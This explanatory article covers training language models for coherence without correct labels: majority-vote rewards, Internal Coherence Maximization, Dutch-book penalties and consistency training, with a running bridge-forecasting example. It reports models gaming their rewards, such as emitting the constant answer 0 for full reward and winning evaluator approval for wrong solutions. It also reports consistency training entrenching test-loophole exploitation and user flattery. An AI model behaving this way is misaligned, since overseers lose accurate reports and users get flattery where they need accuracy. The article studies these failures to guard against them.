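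A model can get a perfect coherence score by treating one outcome as certain, which is much easier than estimating the real probabilities. Suppose it answers the 14 questions about a stock's return as if a small rise were certain. It gives a probability of 1 to every event that includes a small rise and 0 to every other event. These answers fit a probability distribution, so the arbitrage profit is zero. But whenever the return lands in another range, 8 of the 14 answers are completely wrong, and the Brier score is 0.57 (lower is better). If small rises happen on a third of days, the average Brier score is about 0.38. A model that answered 0.5 to every question would give badly inconsistent answers but get a better Brier score of 0.25.

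A penalty for contradictions doesn't prevent this. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the bridge closing and 0.6 to its staying open, it can remove the penalty by moving to 0.5 and 0.5, to 0.31 and 0.69, or to 1 and 0. The small model that Dragonevskiy trained against Dutch books seems to have moved towards the last option, since it ended up almost certain about most items.

### Rewarding the majority answer

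The same thing happens with internal coherence, which many experiments have studied. In one common method, a model answers each problem several times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority, so nobody needs to know the right answer.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer half the time, the right answer 40 percent of the time and something else 10 percent of the time. If each round of training doubles the weight of the majority answer, the wrong answer's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89 over three rounds, while the right answer's falls from 0.40 to 0.09. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward pushes the probability of the model's most probable answer to 1, whether or not it is right. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that exploration that treats all answers alike doesn't change their order, so it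 can keep the right answer's probability above zero but can't make it the most probable.

On problems where the majority is right, the same process removes stray errors, and accuracy often rises at first but can later collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the reward jumped to its maximum while accuracy on test problems fell sharply. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that had to work out how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water. Its reasoning correctly arrived at 68.4 grams, but its final answer was 0. It did the same on a problem about a spinning wheel. Every attempt earned the full reward because they all gave the same answer, 0.

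An evaluator who only repeated the question would have given this model a perfect consistency score. Comparing the answer with the reasoning, or asking two different questions, would have exposed the fault.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Training without correct answers has sometimes worked well. Training on peer prediction scores recovered most of the accuracy a model had lost to deceptive answers. The most impressive results are in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that predict and don't contradict one another, then trains the model on them.

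The search maximises this score for a set $D$ of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$:

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled claims}\big)-I(D)$$

The first part is high if the model, after reading all the other claims and their labels, would have guessed each label. $I(D)$ counts contradictions under a simple rule, for example that two different answers to one problem can't both be true. The number $\alpha$, which starts at 50, sets the balance between the two parts. Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the program builds one up gradually:

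1. Give random labels to a few claims (usually eight) and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, preferably one that the rule connects to a claim with a label. Give it the label that the model finds most probable after reading the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try all the consistent labels for the two claims and keep the pair with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if $U$ has risen. If $U$ has fallen by $d$, keep it with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search goes on.
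5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, sometimes returning to claims that already have labels, and finally train the model on the result.

Step 4 lets the search move away from a bad start by sometimes keeping a change that lowers the score. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82 percent chance of being kept in the first round and about a 21 percent chance in the thousandth.

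The score's consistency rule and its measure of predictability affect the labels differently. Take the claims "lying is more harmless than honesty" and "honesty is more harmless than lying", and a similar pair about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. The rule requires exactly one claim in each pair to be labelled true, but it permits labels that favour honesty and cheating, or lying and cheating. Only the model's own concept of harmlessness links the claims favouring honesty and correct code and leads to both being labelled true. The rule mainly stops the search from giving every claim the same label, which would make the labels very easy to predict. Without the rule, the search almost always gave every claim the same label when comparing chatbot replies, but rarely did so on questions about common misconceptions.

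The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 models after training on labels from different sources.

| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a mathematics problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |
| Which of two chatbot replies is better? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |

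The reference labels are the correct answers for the first three tasks and one human annotator's opinions for the last, where ICM did better than the human labels. People scored only about 60 percent on the blog posts, so ICM brought out an ability that human labels would not have.

Wen and his co-authors also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with high-quality human labels. It was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code.

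The TruthfulQA result is surprising, because repeating a question is a poor way to catch misconceptions that a model has picked up from people. ICM asks for something different. It makes the model sort many claims by a single idea, and a model can apparently recognise a misconception as false even if it would often repeat it. (Llama may also have seen some of the test answers during its original training. Wen and colleagues could not check this, though they doubt that it explains their results.)

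The ICM paper also includes a task designed to make the method fail. The task represents the preferences of someone who likes only poems about the sun. In each pair of poems, the one that mentioned the sun counted as better, but the model was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because it finds an idea that the model already has, and the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. A user with no correct labels would get a coherent set of judgments about something other than the preference they had in mind.

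### Less convenient data

People labeling things that nobody can check will often have messier data than these benchmarks. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with three problems that seem likely in practice. Instead of ICM, they used a method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy by repeatedly showing a model its own earlier labels. They also used methods that read a true-or-false signal from the model's internal activations. They didn't train the models on the labels.

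Their first problem is that they can be misled by conspicuous features that have nothing to do with the truth. Each mathematics problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the researchers altered one at random. Adding a remark that some character agreed with the solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. For comments by politicians and others, the prompt asked which were factually correct, but nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the comments' political leaning better than their accuracy.

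The second problem is a lopsided collection of examples. Someone looking for malicious computer commands will mostly have harmless ones. The researchers used sets in which 50, 99 or 100 percent of the command sequences were safe. They scored each method by how often it ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, so guessing scores 0.5. With 99 or 100 percent safe examples, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. A method that learned from separate, easy labelled statements about which number is larger scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Lopsided data weren't always harmful, though. On mathematics, some methods did as well or better when every training example was wrong, which the researchers had not expected.

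Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would produce high confidence on the mathematics and low confidence on the politics. All the methods that worked without correct labels for the task produced nearly the same confidence on both. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture is unrealistic, and some methods may have learned to tell the two kinds of text apart. Still, a similar mixture arises when a town asks both how rusted a bridge is and whether it is worth saving.

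Combining several methods, or adding some easy questions with known answers, helped only in some cases. Canavan and colleagues worry most that such failures would go unnoticed. People use these methods because they have no correct labels, so they may not find out that a method is tracking politics until something goes badly wrong.

### Why it can work at all

In January 2026, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offered a theory of how a model can improve without new information. They use "coherence" for the probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers, measured on a logarithmic scale:

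$$\chi=\sum_n \log_2 P(a_n\mid a_1,\dots,a_{n-1})$$

The most coherent set of answers is the one that is most probable as a whole, and it may not include the likeliest answer to each question. Suppose a model believes that 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and that the rest never use it on either and divide evenly among four other combinations, including mustard with ketchup. Each of those combinations has 17.5 percent. Mustard is the most popular burger sauce, at 35 percent, but mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair of answers and therefore the most coherent.

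A program can search for coherent answers by replacing one answer at a time, drawing each new answer from the model after showing it all the others. A debate between two copies of a model is this procedure with only two answers. ICM is a similar method that predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

The link with accuracy comes from an old idea in statistics, that a simple pattern which fits the known cases will probably fit new ones. A coherent set of answers is simple in the sense that it takes only about $-\chi$ bits to write down. If someone checks a set of answers on $N$ randomly chosen questions with known answers, then with probability $1-\delta$ its accuracy there differs from its accuracy on all the questions by at most

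$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi+\log_2 e+\log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 known answers and $\delta=0.05$, the limit is 0.11 for a set that takes 10 bits and 0.32 for one that takes 100.

But this requires known answers. When the task has none, Qiu and colleagues argue that the model's original training supplies them indirectly, because the model learned from an enormous amount of mostly informative text. They conjecture that optimising coherence alone then amounts to the same thing, and they support this with an informal argument. They prove only that, among methods that prefer simple answers, measuring simplicity with the model that best matches the distribution of true answers gives the best worst-case guarantee. They take a pretrained model to be the best match available. They also assume that the order in which a model reads examples doesn't matter, which is only roughly true. They have not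 compared their method with its rivals, so they don't claim that it is the best in practice.

They reply that most internally consistent falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories, contradict the text a model has learned from and so get low coherence. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. It seems least likely to be enough for questions like the town's, since no text from before 2035 records whether the bridge closed.

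In their experiments, a model with one billion parameters answered 100 school mathematics problems repeatedly, each time with some of its other answers in view. Its accuracy rose from 25 to 36 percent after 40 rounds. In earlier trials the answers had sometimes collapsed into a narrow set, so the researchers drew half of the new answers without showing the model its latest ones. The best round of each run came around round 20, and accuracy in those best rounds averaged 46 percent. Some of that peak is luck, because it is the best of 40 rounds. Stopping early might still have helped, but choosing the best round requires some way to measure accuracy.

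### Penalties alongside other goals

A more cautious approach keeps the usual training and adds a penalty for incoherence. Andrews argues for penalties based on the theorems about probabilities and choices. A developer can invent as many betting or shopping problems as it likes and compute the penalty from the model's answers, without paying anyone for labels. A second model could look for problems that the first still gets wrong. Because the tests are complete, such a penalty covers everything the chosen axioms require of those answers, whereas training on negations alone does not enforce the other rules. Andrews would use the penalties only to supplement other training, because they allow the model to hold any coherent beliefs. He cites several studies in which training reduced incoherence, but he has not tested his own penalties in training.

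Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want to go further and train models for self-consistency in general. They start from failures that are invisible in a single answer. If a model praises an essay when the user claims to have written it and criticises it otherwise, each reply may look reasonable, and only the comparison shows that the model is flattering the user. They propose to maximise

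$$\mathcal L(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\phi(x_{1:n},y_{1:n})\big]$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the ordinary training goal for a model with parameters $\theta$, $\phi$ scores how well the answers $y$ to related inputs $x$ fit together, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of consistency. A developer could instead require consistency strictly, or pull the model towards the nearest consistent version of itself. Pres and colleagues think it is often easier to recognise that two answers contradict each other than to write the right answer. They also warn that a model trained only for consistency could learn to be so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict, and that consistency may make the model less flexible. They therefore want to keep $\mathcal L$ in the training objective.

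It would stop a model from being certain of one imagined outcome for bridges with known histories. A developer would have to test whether this effect carries over to ten-year questions, where only the second term applies.

Consistency training can also make a bad habit stronger. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave open models one of several faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training across 602 runs. Training reduced the exploitation of test loopholes in 63 percent of the relevant runs, but it reduced flattery in only 25 percent. In the flattery test, the models had learned to confirm a user's arithmetic even when it was wrong. They did this in much the same way every time, so their answers already agreed with one another, while the loophole tricks varied a lot. Flattery rose by about 20 percentage points in Llama models without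 instruction training but hardly changed in those with it. Because the faults were artificial, the percentages are weak evidence about commercial models, but the results are a good reason to fix known bad habits before training for consistency.

Training on real outcomes avoids much of this, because accurate probabilities are automatically close to coherent. The small model in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* became more consistent, but unevenly. Its arbitrage violations fell by a third on reworded questions and by two thirds on questions where one event implies another, but the overall improvement was only 4 percent by the statistical measure. Because the training didn't use the consistency checks, an evaluator could still use them as an independent test.

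### Keeping the scores useful

A developer who trains a model on coherence should test it on kinds of check that weren't used in training, not just on new questions of the same kind. Paleka and colleagues' self-repairing forecaster improved on the checks it used, but the gains didn't carry over to others. If training uses negations and rewordings, the test could use conditional probabilities and sets of alternatives. A town that buys a model should ask the developer which checks it was trained on and give little weight to its results on them.

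Held-out checks can't detect a model that is certain of one imagined outcome, but the evidence score can, as long as it isn't used as a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned rewards when an evaluator judged its solutions correct. After long training, it had learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions, and its accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The same could happen with a judge that checks claims against the town's file if the developer trained the model on that judge's scores. The town should therefore use a judge and a file that played no part in training. In the same experiments, including the correct answers for just 1 percent of the prompts prevented the collapse, which suggests a way to protect the training itself.

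The validation also has to be repeated after training, on bridges whose outcomes became known too late for the model to have learned them. If incoherence has fallen by 80 percent but the Brier score hasn't changed, the town's forecasts are more consistent but no better. Even if accuracy has improved, coherence may no longer show which answers to trust, because it will hardly vary from one bridge to the next. Africa and Mani also recommend retesting for other faults, using models of the size that people will use in practice. In their few runs with 70-billion-parameter models, consistency training made the models exploit loopholes more, although it had usually reduced this behavior in smaller models.
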